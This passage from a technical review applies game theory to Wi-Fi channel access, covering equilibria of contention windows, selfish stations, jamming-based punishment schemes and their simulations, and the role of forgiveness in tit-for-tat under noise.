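Chen and Leneutre prove that with patient players every common window from W₀ to W* is then an equilibrium, where W₀ is the smallest window that still gives a positive payoff. A station that raises its window gets a lower payoff, and the others don't raise theirs. A station that lowers its window gains until the others match it, after which every station gets a lower payoff than before. Common windows above W* are not equilibria, because a station that lowers its window gains at once and keeps part of the gain after the others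 match it.

That leaves many equilibria, most of them poor. For twenty stations with fixed windows and the timings above, W₀ is 9 and W* is 375, which makes 367 equilibria. All of them are fair, since every station uses the same window, but only W* is efficient. At W* the channel spends about 83 percent of its time carrying data that arrives. At a window of 9 it spends under 6 percent, yet no station can do better by changing its own window.

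Chen and Leneutre computed W* for two modes of Wi-Fi. In basic mode, a station sends its data straight away. With RTS/CTS, it first sends a short request and waits for a short reply, so a collision destroys only the request and wastes about as much time as eight empty slots. They then simulated both modes and recorded the window that maximised each node's payoff.

| Stations | W*, basic mode | Simulated average | W*, RTS/CTS | Simulated average |
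|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 75.6 | 22 | 22.9 |
| 20 | 336 | 337.4 | 48 | 46.4 |
| 50 | 879 | 880.5 | 116 | 114.2 |

The simulated averages are within about 4 percent of the theory, which confirms where the peak lies but not that selfish stations would stay there. The basic-mode windows are far larger than the usual starting window of 16, and Chen and Leneutre concede that they may seem too long for some uses, since the payoff doesn't account for delay.

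### Searching for W*

A station that knows how many others are present can calculate W*. Otherwise the stations have to find it by experiment, and Chen and Leneutre give a procedure for doing so together:

1. One station announces a search and a starting window, which everybody adopts.
2. It raises its window by 1, tells the others to do the same, waits for them and measures its own payoff for a while.
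3. It keeps going up as long as its payoff rises. If the very first step up lowers the payoff, it goes down step by step instead.
4. When the payoff starts to fall, it announces the last window before the fall as W*.

Selfish stations have a reason to take part in the search because they will all use the same window afterward, so the window that is best for the searcher is best for everyone. The searcher gains nothing by lying about the result. If it announces a window below W*, the others adopt that window and everyone does worse, including the searcher. If it announces a window above W* but uses W* itself, the others detect the smaller window and match it, so everyone ends up at W*.

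The second lie does bring a small gain. If the searcher in a group of twenty announces a window of 1,023 but uses the best window itself, it earns about 2.4 times its fair share in the first round and exactly its fair share after that. It is never punished for the lie, because the others' response only brings it to where it would have been anyway. Chen and Leneutre call the gain negligible, which is correct for a station that expects to stay for thousands of rounds. But the search has to be run again whenever the number of stations changes much, and a liar can gain each time.

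Measurement noise is a more practical problem. If twenty stations all raise their window from 32 to 33, each station's throughput rises by about 2 percent. In ten seconds each station delivers about thirty packets, and chance can easily change that count by five. A searcher that stops at the first drop in its payoff would probably stop almost at once. Even without noise, climbing from 32 to 336 in steps of 1 takes 304 steps, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

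Čagalj and colleagues avoided much of this in their own upward search. Their cheats started at a window of 5, went up in steps of 5, and continued only if throughput had grown by at least 10 percent. A station that has moved up jams the others' packets until they follow. In a simulation with seven cheats among twenty stations, the search stopped at a window of 20, which was also the best common window for the seven.

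### A rule that only moves windows down

The matching rule has no step that raises a window. If one station raises its window alone, it loses throughput, and the others don't follow because they copy the smallest window. Any drop below W*, whatever its cause, therefore lasts until someone runs a new search.

The rule lets stations adjust their windows when others leave, but not when others join. If fifteen of twenty stations leave, the remaining five would do better with a smaller window. Any of them gains by lowering its window, and the others then match it. If fifteen stations join a group of five, the best window is larger, but the rule cannot raise the window the stations use. Twenty stations that keep the window that suited five carry about an eighth less data than they could.

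Measurement errors are worse because they accumulate. In a ten-second round, each of twenty stations at the best window delivers about fifty packets. A neighbour that estimates a station's window from fifty random draws is typically off by about 8 percent in either direction. The rule picks the lowest of the twenty estimates, which is usually about 15 percent too low. Every station then adopts that estimate, and the next round repeats the error from the lower window. After ten rounds the common window has fallen from 375 to about 75, although no station has cheated. After twenty rounds, a little over three minutes, it is below 16 and the channel carries less than a quarter of the data it carried at the start.

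Better measurement slows this down but does not stop it. *CWmin Estimation and Collision Identification in Wi-Fi Systems* (Yazdani-Abyaneh and Krunz, 2021) presents a method for an access point to estimate each station's window from the idle time between its packets. In simulations, the method was 100 percent accurate with three stations, 98.8 percent with six and 96.3 percent with nine. If errors are independent, a 3.7 percent error rate gives a 29 percent chance that at least one of nine readings in a round is wrong.

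Chen and Leneutre therefore suggest a generous version of the rule for practical use. Each station averages the others' windows over several past rounds and reacts only if one of those averages is below a set fraction of its own window. This makes false alarms rarer, but a station that does react still sets its window to the smallest average, and nothing raises it again.

Banchs and colleagues simulated how a short disturbance affects CRISP, an earlier design by another researcher that punishes cheating harshly, with windows of 2 and 1. They hit one of fifteen honest stations with a one-second burst of errors. That station classified the others as cheaters and dropped its window to 2. The others dropped to 2 in reply and eventually to 1, and total throughput stayed close to zero for the rest of the 300-second run.

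### How patient the stations have to be

A small cut in the window is hard to deter because, as on the two-sender channel, the payoff is nearly flat around its peak. If one of twenty stations at the best window of 375 drops to 337, it earns about 11 percent more for one round. Once the others have matched it, each station earns about 0.06 percent less than at the start. The deviator's losses take roughly 190 rounds, or 32 minutes, to cancel its gain.

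Chen and Leneutre's δ implies that neighbours stay in contact for 28 hours on average, and over that time a node that cuts its window loses more than it gains. But their paper is about mobile networks, and in their multi-hop simulation the nodes have a range of 250 metres and move at up to 5 metres per second. At top speed, a node crosses the 500-metre-wide circle around a stationary neighbour in 100 seconds, or ten rounds. It can then use its small window among new neighbours that have not yet had time to match it.

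The same timings determine the highest common window that the rule can sustain among twenty stations for different lengths of stay. The figures assume a detection lag of one round and windows that stay fixed after collisions.

| δ | Average stay | Highest window the rule can hold | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 28 hours | 375 | none |
| 0.983 | 10 minutes | about 320 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 100 seconds | about 150 | 4% |
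| 0.5 | 20 seconds | about 25 | 53% |

The assumed 28-hour horizon matters less than it seems. Because the peak is flat, small cuts to the window are tempting but nearly harmless, and stations that stay ten minutes lose almost nothing. Losses become serious when contacts last only a few rounds, and a single impatient station can cause them because every station matches the smallest window.

### Stations that cannot all hear each other

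In a multi-hop network a station hears only its neighbours, and the number of neighbours varies from station to station. Searching together for one best window is therefore pointless, because a window that suits one neighbourhood may not suit the next. Chen and Leneutre have each node start with the window that would be best for itself and its neighbours alone, then follow the matching rule. The smallest window spreads from neighbour to neighbour until the whole connected network uses it. They prove that this common window is an equilibrium, because a node that raises its window loses to its neighbours, and a node that lowers it pulls everyone, including itself, further below the window that would be best for it.

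A test of the result used 100 moving nodes in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 metres, with the RTS/CTS exchange. The smallest of the nodes' preferred windows was 26. When every node used 26, each got at least 96 percent of the best payoff it could have had by varying the window, and the total payoff was 3 percent below the maximum.

Chen and Leneutre's simulation does not test whether the rule would reach a window of 26 and stay there, because they set every node to that window by hand. The result also depends on the RTS/CTS exchange, which makes collisions waste so little airtime that, as they report, the payoff hardly changes with the window when there are many nodes.

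At this density a node has about twenty others in range on average, but 26 is close to the best RTS/CTS window for a group of five. A few nodes with few neighbours therefore set the window for every node. The node with the fewest neighbours would do much more harm in basic mode, which has no RTS/CTS exchange. There, a node with a single neighbour would choose a window of about 27. If that window spread to a neighbourhood of twenty, the neighbourhood would carry about half as much data as it could.

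### Other ways to take more than a share

A station can also gain by changing settings that the matching rule does not cover. Each station waits until the channel has been idle for a short fixed time before it starts its countdown. *Real-Time Misbehavior Detection in IEEE 802.11e Based WLANs* reports that a cheat among ten normal stations can get 10 percent more throughput either by cutting its window parameter from 15 to less than 7 or by shortening the fixed wait from 2 slots to 1. Neighbours that compare only windows would miss the shorter wait.

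Some small windows are also legitimate. Wi-Fi sorts traffic into four classes with separate settings, and *Wi-Fi* (2025), a survey, describes this as the default way to access the channel. Voice traffic has the highest priority and uses a small window. A station that copied the smallest window it saw, without checking the class, would treat a neighbour's phone call as an attack and push every station to the voice setting. *Towards Ultra-High Reliability in Wi-Fi 8* (2026) describes a further complication in the next generation of the standard, a mode in which qualifying stations temporarily bypass ordinary contention.

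Stations can also abuse the data rate setting. Sending more slowly makes a station's packets more robust, but each packet then occupies the channel for longer. Suppose two stations take equal turns sending packets of 12,000 bits, one at 11 Mbit/s and the other at 1 Mbit/s. The fast station's packet takes 1.1 milliseconds and the slow one's takes 12 milliseconds, so each station gets about 0.9 Mbit/s before overheads. The slow station's caution mostly hurts the fast one. In *The 802.11 MAC Protocol Leads to Inefficient Equilibria*, first presented in 2005, Tan and Guttag (2026) showed by analysis and simulation that stations can reach equilibria that use the channel inefficiently when they choose their data rates or packet sizes selfishly.

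*Joint Rate Adaptation and Medium Access in Wireless LANs* extends the matching rule to this case. Each station adopts the smallest window it has seen and the longest time that any station has occupied the channel with one packet. Once all packets take equally long, a station that lowers its rate fits fewer bits into its own time, so the loss in throughput falls on that station. The paper proves that, for any given window and assuming many stations, the choice of rates has exactly one equilibrium. In the cases it computes, the best possible total throughput is only a few percent higher than at that equilibrium.

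The choice of a common window is harder once stations have different channel conditions, because they no longer agree on the best one. The paper illustrates this with invented throughputs for two stations at each common window:

| Common window | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.163 |
| 5 | less than 0.160 | 0.166 |

Station 1's preferred window is 4, and station 2's is 5. From 5, station 1 gains by going down to 4. From 4, station 2 gains by going down to 3, and station 1 then gains by going down to 2. They stop at 2, where both have lower payoffs than at 4. Neither can bring the windows back up by raising its own, because the other would not follow.

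In the paper's numerical experiments, which involved no radio hardware, such losses were moderate. With 12 identical stations, the equilibrium window was 220 and the best window was 265. With 27 stations, they were 710 and 905. For 12 stations, common windows between 100 and 500 still gave at least 85 percent of the best total. When the stations had randomly chosen signal strengths, the best total was on average at most 12 percent above the equilibrium total, and never more than 25 percent above.

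### Tests on real cards

Banchs and colleagues built a prototype that uses a milder rule than copying the smallest window. Every 100 milliseconds, each station compares its throughput with everyone else's and sends more often if the others got more. It also moves back towards the best window when the channel as a whole is doing worse than it could. Stations can therefore return to the best window after a false alarm, which the matching rule does not allow. The proofs are also broader. They show that if all the others follow the algorithm, no station can get more than its fair share at the best window, even by changing several settings over time, and that the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

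They installed the algorithm on laptops with ordinary Atheros Wi-Fi cards. Two laptops sent data to a third laptop as fast as they could, in five 300-second runs for each combination of settings. In the runs below, the first laptop always followed the algorithm, and the second either followed it or kept a fixed window.

| Second laptop's choice | Second laptop (Mbit/s) | First laptop (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
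| Follows the algorithm | 14.92 | 14.91 |
| Window 2 | 14.51 | 12.44 |
| Window 4 | 14.78 | 13.83 |
| Window 8 | 14.82 | 14.89 |
| Window 16 | 14.15 | 15.05 |
| Window 32 | 12.97 | 14.74 |
| Window 128 | 7.78 | 12.87 |

No fixed window beat following the algorithm, but the margin was small. At a window of 8, the second laptop lost 0.1 Mbit/s, less than the variation between runs. An owner who cheated would have gained nothing and would hardly have noticed any punishment.

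A test with two senders also leaves out the crowding that makes cheating dangerous. When both laptops fixed their windows at 2, each still got 13.2 Mbit/s. By the formula τ = 2/(W + 1), half of the busy slots should have been collisions, and throughput should have fallen by much more. The receiver may often have decoded the stronger of two colliding packets, or the cards may not have counted down as the formula assumes. Either way, testing for the collapse that theory predicts with twenty aggressive stations would take a larger experiment. In simulations of ten stations by Banchs and colleagues, a single station that switched to a window of 2 stopped benefiting within a few tens of seconds.

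In more recent hardware work, *BLADE* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts windows jointly without considering cheats. Each transmitter measures how busy the channel is, as the ratio of transmissions to idle slots, and widens or narrows its window accordingly. In tests that included commercial access points, the scheme cut the longest packet delays to less than a fifth under heavy contention. Windows can widen as well as narrow because every station is expected to comply. If one station kept a small window, the channel would look busier, the compliant stations would widen their windows, and the cheat would get even more of the channel.

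## Detecting a deviator and punishing only that one

In two-player tit-for-tat, each player knows who deviated because there is only one other player, and retaliation hurts only that player. Neither is true on a channel shared by twenty stations. If the others copy a deviator, the nineteen that kept the agreement end up as badly off as the one that broke it.

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem requires, roughly, that a group be able to punish each of its members separately. Čagalj and colleagues argue that this is possible on a radio channel. Only one station in a neighbourhood can transmit successfully at a time, so the others can tell whose packet is on the air and jam only that packet. Their scheme is for stations that all want to maximize their throughput and will break the Wi-Fi standard to do so.

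### Comparing throughputs

A station in this scheme does not estimate its neighbours' windows. It measures every station's throughput, including its own, over an observation period of T_obs seconds. Station i treats station j as a deviator if

r_j / r_i > 1 + ε

where r_i and r_j are the two throughputs and ε is a tolerance margin.

The margin is necessary because stations with equal windows get unequal throughputs over short periods. In one simulation, Čagalj and colleagues kept twenty-nine of thirty stations at a window of 30 and varied the window of the last. When that station also used 30, it got 1.06 times the throughput of the neighbour judging it, so a margin of 5 percent would have misclassified an honest station as a deviator. Margins above 10 percent, or observation periods of 15 seconds or more, reduced the false alarms but left more stations with windows slightly below 30 undetected.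 Windows of 20 or less were easy to detect.

The false alarms occur because the packet counts are small. Thirty stations with a window of 30 collide so often that, by a rough calculation, each delivers only about eleven packets in five seconds. A lead of one packet is then already 9 percent, and chance often produces a lead of four or five. A wide margin reduces false alarms but can miss small deviations. A station that cuts its window from 30 to 25 delivers about 21 percent more packets than each of its neighbours, and with a margin of 20 percent they would miss it about half the time. But if the common window is close to the best one, such a small deviation does the others little harm, which favours a wide margin.

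### A penalty that cancels the gain

The penalty for a deviator i, as judged by station j, is the difference between their throughputs:

P_i = r_i − r_j if i sends more often than j, and 0 otherwise

After the penalty, the deviator has r_i − P_i = r_j, exactly what the punisher has. This may look too mild, since it only restores equality. But the more often i sends, the lower r_j becomes, and i ends up with the same reduced throughput. If i sends less often than j, it pays no penalty but gets less throughput anyway. Its payoff therefore peaks where it sends exactly as often as j. (The argument fails if some station transmits in every slot, because the others then get nothing whatever they do.)

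The punishers impose the penalty by blocking the deviator's packets for a time

T_jam = (r_j/r_i − 1) × T_obs

where j is now the deviator and i the punisher. Suppose that a station uses a window of 10 while its neighbours use 30. By the formula τ = 2/(W + 1), it delivers about 3.2 packets for each one of theirs. After observing this for 20 seconds, a neighbour blocks it for 44 seconds. Over the full 64 seconds the two deliver the same amount, provided that the neighbour's throughput stays constant. When r_i is close to zero the formula gives an enormous time, so Čagalj and colleagues cap it.

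Because the punishment is proportional to the measured lead, a false alarm at a ratio of 1.06 keeps an honest station off the air for only about a second. The blocking can last longer when many neighbours are watching, because any one of them can block the station, and the neighbour whose count happens to overstate its lead the most determines the duration. The scheme also fails to punish a station that leaves before the first observation period ends, so that station keeps everything it gained.

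### Jamming the offender's packets

A punisher reads each packet's header, which names the sender. If the sender is the deviator, the punisher switches from receiving to transmitting and garbles the rest of the packet. There is enough time for this because, according to Čagalj and colleagues, the switch takes about 5 microseconds and a data packet lasts about 700. The header stays intact, so the other stations can still read how long the channel will be busy. Otherwise, Wi-Fi's rules would make them wait longer than necessary before their next attempt.

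Čagalj and colleagues tested this in ns-2, a network simulator, with twenty stations, ten of which cheated while the rest followed the standard. When the cheats all used the same window, they did best at 30. Without jamming, a cheat got more throughput the further it cut its window below 30, but with jamming it did best at 30.

Jamming takes away the deviator's gain, but a station that goes on deviating still occupies the channel with its garbled packets. Čagalj and colleagues also added a rule for the offender: if others jam its packets for some time, it raises its window by 5 and tries again. They compared throughputs with and without this rule, averaged over 1,000 seconds:

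| Deviators among the ten cheats | Deviators (kB/s) | Other cheats (kB/s) | Standard stations (kB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, stays at window 10 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| One, starts at 10 and raises its window when jammed | 11.6 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| Three, stay at windows 5, 10 and 15 | 2.6 to 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Three, start at 5, 10 and 15 and raise their windows when jammed | 10.2 to 10.4 | 10.2 | 2.0 |

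Selective punishment spares compliant nodes only if the deviator gives in. Jamming equalised the cheats' throughputs in every case, but compliant nodes still lost about a third of their throughput when one deviator kept cheating despite the jamming, and three quarters when three did.

As the last column shows, stations that follow the Wi-Fi standard get about a fifth of what the cheats get even when the scheme works, because the scheme only keeps cheats from exploiting one another. Čagalj and colleagues expect every station to join the cheats eventually, and they argue that the network would then run at least as efficiently as ordinary Wi-Fi.

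### Moving the group to a better window

The penalty depends only on the gap between two stations, so the group can enforce any common window above 1. Each such window is an equilibrium, much as in the folk theorem, and the group still has to find the best one.

The matching rule lowers every station to the smallest window. Jamming has the opposite effect, because the station that sends least often treats all the others as deviators and jams them until they slow down. A single station can therefore move the whole group to a larger window. Each station sets a random timer of up to 20 seconds, and the first whose timer runs out raises its window by 5. It then gets less throughput than its neighbours and starts jamming them. They cancel their timers and raise their windows until all throughputs are equal again. After 20 seconds at the new window, each station compares its throughput with what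 it had before, and the search ends when the gain is too small. In the simulation with seven cheats, this search stopped at a window of 20.

A station that changes its window first loses by doing so, because the old window was an equilibrium. Čagalj and colleagues reply that the game never ends, so a finite number of short losses does not change a player's long-run average. But a laptop that stays on the network for only ten minutes does lose a little.

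A cheating station could also abuse this mechanism by jamming its neighbours without cause, so that they raise their windows and it gets more of the channel. But the others then observe its higher throughput and jam it in turn, until every station's window is too large. The cheat is then worse off than at the start, so a station that wants throughput has no reason to try this. A station that wants to damage the network does have a reason, but Čagalj and colleagues assume that no station has this aim.

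### What the scheme requires

Čagalj and colleagues assume that every station has an authentic identifier. Without one, a cheat could send under a neighbour's address, and the group would jam the neighbour. They also assume that all stations hear each other, stay in place and always have packets of the same size to send. If two groups cannot hear each other, a station within range of both gets too little throughput in each. Stations that send short packets get less throughput than their neighbours even if nobody cheats, so they would accuse everyone else of cheating. For these cases Čagalj and colleagues recommend comparing how long stations wait before sending instead of their throughputs.

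Banchs and colleagues also object that existing Wi-Fi devices cannot jam selected packets and that adding this function would require complex hardware changes. Čagalj and colleagues themselves hoped to find a less intrusive punishment. They discuss an earlier proposal in which the receiver sets how long the sender must wait before each packet, and sets a longer wait if the sender cut the previous wait short. This hurts only the offender and needs no jamming, but it requires changing the Wi-Fi protocol and fails if the sender and receiver collude.

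A station with ordinary hardware can punish an offender by jamming the whole channel. *Punishment in Selfish Wireless Networks* (Levin, 2006) proposes this for networks whose devices relay each other's traffic. Without help from other stations, the punisher floods the channel with meaningless broadcasts, which reduces the offender's payoff to zero. But the flood also stops every other connection within two hops and drains the punisher's battery.

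### Punishing without knowing who deviated

If stations can change their addresses at will, nobody can single out an offender. Jerzy Konorski designed CRISP for this case in *A Game-Theoretic Study of CSMA/CA under a Backoff Attack* (2006). Each station can infer how many cheats there are from the successful transmissions it observes. It punishes them by using a small window itself, so the punishment falls on everyone.

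Konorski's strategy, CRISP, needs neither authentic identifiers nor special hardware, but it recognises only two kinds of cheating, windows of 2 and 1. When Banchs and colleagues simulated a selfish station that chose the best window for itself, the station picked one slightly above 2. CRISP did not react, and the honest stations got very little throughput. Banchs and colleagues designed a competing scheme, and they also ran the simulation in which a one-second burst of errors shut the channel down.

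*Credibility of threats to jam anonymous traffic remapping attacks* describes a different approach for anonymous stations, aimed at cheats that label ordinary traffic as high priority. An honest station with unsatisfactory service attaches a notice to its own packets, warning that it is ready to look for cheats, for example by classifying the packets it overhears, and to jam selected packets. Jamming can then depend on a packet's contents instead of its sender.

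Phan, Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks*, use even less information. They study a slotted channel like the one with two senders, but with N stations that should each transmit with probability 1/N. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so each station keeps to a fixed cycle:

1. In a review phase of L slots, it transmits with probability 1/N and counts how many of its own packets the receivers acknowledge.
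2. If the share of slots with an acknowledged packet is more than B below the expected value, it concludes that somebody deviated.
3. For the next M slots, it transmits in every slot if it found a deviation, and otherwise continues with probability 1/N. Then a new review begins.

In an example with five stations, each should transmit with probability 0.2 and succeed in about 8.2 percent of slots. If one station transmits with probability 0.7 instead, each of the others succeeds in only 3.1 percent. With B = 0.04 and a limit on memory, the best cycle against this deviator is a review of 23 slots followed by 94 slots of reward or punishment.

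In these 23 slots a station expects about 1.9 successes, and the test fails only if it has none. An honest station among honest neighbours has a 14 percent chance of that, so more than half of all reviews lead at least one station to punish by mistake:

| Honest stations that punish by mistake | Probability | What happens in the next 94 slots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | All continue as agreed |
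| One | 38% | It delivers as much as all five did together, and the other four deliver nothing |
| Two or more | 15% | Nobody delivers anything |

Total throughput falls by only about 12 percent, because a lone punisher uses the channel as efficiently as the group did. The mistakes are also fair over time, since each station is equally likely to benefit. At least one of the four compliant stations detects the deviation in 93 percent of reviews, and the deviator then gets nothing for 94 slots. Phan and colleagues prove that longer reviews can make the efficiency loss as small as the designer likes. Longer reviews require more memory and longer punishments, which for this deviator approach 2.5 times the length of the review.

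This test requires the number of stations to stay constant. If a sixth station joins and transmits with the same probability as the rest, every station's chance of an empty review rises from 14 to 21 percent.

A deviator can also exploit the fixed cycle by complying during the 23 slots of the review and transmitting in every slot of the next 94, when nobody is checking. It would get about 2.7 times the throughput of a compliant station. Phan and colleagues are aware of this, and their guarantee for stations that see only their own acknowledgements covers only deviators that keep one transmission probability throughout.

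The loophole closes under the assumption that every station can tell whether a slot was idle, successful or a collision. Five compliant stations leave about 33 percent of slots idle, but if one of them deviates by transmitting with probability 0.7, only 12 percent are idle. All stations count the same idle slots and so reach the same verdict. After a passed review, they can start the next one at once, which leaves no unobserved phase to exploit. With long enough reviews, no deviation gains more than an arbitrarily small amount. The assumption is hard to meet on a real radio channel, where two stations often disagree about whether a slot was idle.

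Phan and colleagues only sketch the method for Wi-Fi. A station would compare its throughput with the value expected at the best common window and drop its own window to 1 if its throughput fell too far short. All their results are proofs and numerical examples.

### Retaliating without jamming

In *An adaptive tit-for-tat strategy for IEEE 802.11 CSMA/CA protocol* (2012), Boyer, Robert and colleagues argue that jamming is inappropriate and propose retaliation in kind instead. Stations monitor each other and behave selfishly themselves if any station misbehaves. Wi-Fi divides the channel unevenly over short periods even when every station is honest, so a reputation mechanism makes the rule tolerate occasional misjudgements. Boyer and colleagues presented an earlier version, meant for places such as public hotspots, at a conference in January 2012.

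This kind of retaliation uses only what a station can already do, but it is not selective, so it harms compliant stations in range as well as the offender. It enforces the Wi-Fi standard's own behaviour, so the stations don't have to search for the best contention window, but they forgo the throughput that a better window would bring. *Concevoir une stratégie de défense face aux comportements égoïstes de noeuds* (Rousseau, 2011), a master's thesis from the same research group, applies tit-for-tat to the contention window and adds a generosity factor to allow for the unreliability of the radio channel.

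Banchs and colleagues also punish collectively, but they calculate how much punishment is enough. Their algorithm never has to decide who cheated. Let r* be each station's fair share at the best common window, and D the throughput that the whole channel loses because of the cheating and the retaliation. If one of n stations cheats and gets r_s while each honest station gets r, the total is

r_s + (n − 1)r = nr* − D

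The honest stations retaliate until the cheat's lead, r_s − r, is no more than D/(n − 1). Adding (n − 1)(r_s − r) to both sides of the equation gives nr_s on the left and at most nr* on the right, so the cheat gets no more than its fair share.

For example, suppose ten stations have a fair share of 10 each, and the conflict reduces the total from 100 to 91. The largest lead allowed is 9/9 = 1, so the cheat gets 10 and the nine honest stations get 9 each. The cheat gains nothing, but the honest stations bear the whole loss.

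Retaliation also has to be quick without being excessive, since honest stations that overreact start punishing each other. Banchs and colleagues derive a limit on how strongly a station may adjust in each round and use half of it. In simulations with ten stations, an adjustment ten times stronger made the windows fluctuate widely. When the adjustment was ten times weaker, a cheat still had about 1 Mbit/s of extra throughput after five minutes. Simulated cheats that switched between small and large windows to avoid punishment did no better than a station that followed the algorithm.

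Čagalj and colleagues tested their scheme only in the simulator, whereas Banchs and colleagues also ran theirs on laptops. There too, the laptop that punished a cheat with a window of 2 lost more throughput than the cheat did.

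## Misread signals and how much to forgive

A false alarm in a Wi-Fi throughput test makes an honest station lose some packets. Under tit-for-tat the loss can be far larger, because the other side responds to the retaliation as if it were a new offence. In the two-player game, this loss can be calculated exactly.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an implementation error, the intended move fails, as when a relay tries to forward a packet but the packet is lost on a bad channel. In a perception error, the move succeeds but the other player misreads it. Tit-for-tat reacts to both in the same way.

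### One mistake and its echo

A mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off the same alternating defections as a deliberate one, an echo that only another mistake can end. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player then averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. In each round of the echo, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the one due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the one due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until a mistaken cooperation restarts the echo.

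Suppose mistakes are rare and equally likely in either direction. A mistake by either player ends a spell of mutual cooperation, but only one of the two possible mistakes during an echo restores it. The players therefore spend twice as much time in echoes as in mutual cooperation and, by the same reasoning, twice as much as in mutual defection. So they cooperate in a quarter of all rounds and defect in a quarter, while A exploits B in a quarter and B exploits A in a quarter. The average payoff is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

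According to *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result is the same for any error probability between 0 and 1/2. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise. Lower noise still delays the damage. If each move goes wrong once in a thousand times, about two thirds of pairs get through a 200-round game without a mistake.

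Errors are worse when they go in only one direction, because two tit-for-tat players never leave mutual defection unless a defection is sometimes misread as cooperation. In a network, a collision can make a forwarded packet look dropped, but nothing makes a dropped packet look forwarded. If one cooperative move in a hundred looks like a defection, two tit-for-tat players reach permanent mutual defection after about 150 rounds on average, and from then on each earns 1 per round.

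### How much forgiveness is safe

The simplest remedy is to let some defections pass. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after a defection. If both players use it, the retaliation that follows a mistake ends the first time either one forgives. One mistake leads to (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is nine if q is 0.1 and two if q is 1/3.

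An opponent can take advantage of this, so q has a ceiling. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). Without discounting, two kinds of opponent set the limit:

1. An opponent that always defects meets forgiveness in a share q of the rounds and earns qT + (1 − q)P. That is no more than R as long as q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.
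2. An opponent that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R at once. With probability 1 − q it meets a retaliation in the next round and loses R − S. The lapse does not pay as long as q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3 here.

The safe level is the smaller of the two, min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)), or 1/3 with these payoffs. The formula is Molander's, and the name generous tit-for-tat comes from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who studied the rule in 1992. (The Stanford Encyclopedia prints the formula and then gives 25 percent for these payoffs, but the formula yields one third.)

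Discounting lowers the maximum forgiveness rate because retaliation comes a round after the gain from defecting. With discount factor δ, the second condition becomes q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). A player can forgive up to 26 percent of defections at δ = 0.9, 11 percent at δ = 0.75, and none at δ = 2/3, the threshold for plain tit-for-tat.

The next table compares the benefit of forgiveness with its drawback. The second column assumes that one move in a hundred goes wrong, and the last two assume no errors.

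| Chance of forgiving | Two such players each earn | An opponent that always defects earns | An opponent that defects every other round earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2.83 | 1.20 | 2.58 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 33% | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

Nearly all of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first few percent. When errors are much rarer than forgiveness, the loss per round is roughly the error rate divided by q, so at an error rate of 1 percent, a player who forgives one defection in ten recovers most of the payoff lost to the echo. Raising q from 33 to 50 percent adds 0.01 to the player's payoff and makes the player worth exploiting. The highest q that deters exploitation also depends on the opponent's δ, which a player seldom knows, so there is a good case for staying well below that limit.

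Forgiving at random is harder to exploit than forgiving by a fixed rule. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, ignores every isolated mistake. But an opponent that has worked out the rule can defect every other round without retaliation, averaging 4 points per round.

Tolerant rules did well when people or programs played with noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tournament in which every move had a 10 percent chance of being altered. Tit-for-tat came sixth of twenty-one, behind tit-for-two-tats and two versions of a program that estimates how responsive its opponent is. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports experiments with human players whose intended moves sometimes went wrong. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection.

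More noise does not always call for more forgiveness. As the error rate approaches one half, moves carry hardly any information and a tit-for-tat player becomes indistinguishable from a random one, against whom the best reply is to defect every time. One simulation suggested that stinginess works better at high noise, but critics objected that the strategies it tested were not representative.

### What the theory now covers

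Generous tit-for-tat is a reactive strategy, meaning that it looks only at the opponent's last move. Lesigang and colleagues have now described every symmetric equilibrium among reactive strategies in additive games, without discounting. In the donation game, where help costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, their theorem leaves three families:

- Cooperative strategies always return help, and help after a refusal with probability at most 1 − c/b.
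- Uncooperative strategies always return a refusal, and help after help with probability at most c/b.
- Equalizers help more often after help than after a refusal, by a margin of exactly c/b. Every opponent then earns the same, whatever it does.

The first family is generous tit-for-tat, with plain tit-for-tat at one end, and its ceiling on forgiveness, 1 − c/b, agrees with Molander's formula. If the benefit of help is three times its cost, a player can forgive up to two thirds of refusals. A strategy at the ceiling is also an equalizer, so its opponent loses nothing by refusing every time, which makes this a weak kind of equilibrium to build a protocol on. The theorem does not cover the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 because they are not additive. For those payoffs, the stricter limit set by occasional defection applies.

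The theorem also covers games with more than two moves, which are closer to what a network device can do. In one example, full help costs the giver 1 and brings the recipient 3, while moderate help costs 0.5 and brings 2. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium even if players answer an outright refusal with moderate help every time, because the refuser gets 2 a round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

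To study which equilibrium a population reaches, Lesigang and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who copied successful strategies. In the example above, equilibria with moderate help resisted invasion best, although everyone would have been better off with full help. When full help brought 3.5, the two kinds of equilibrium were about equally robust, and full cooperation was much more common, partly because random changes of strategy produced it more easily.

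### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

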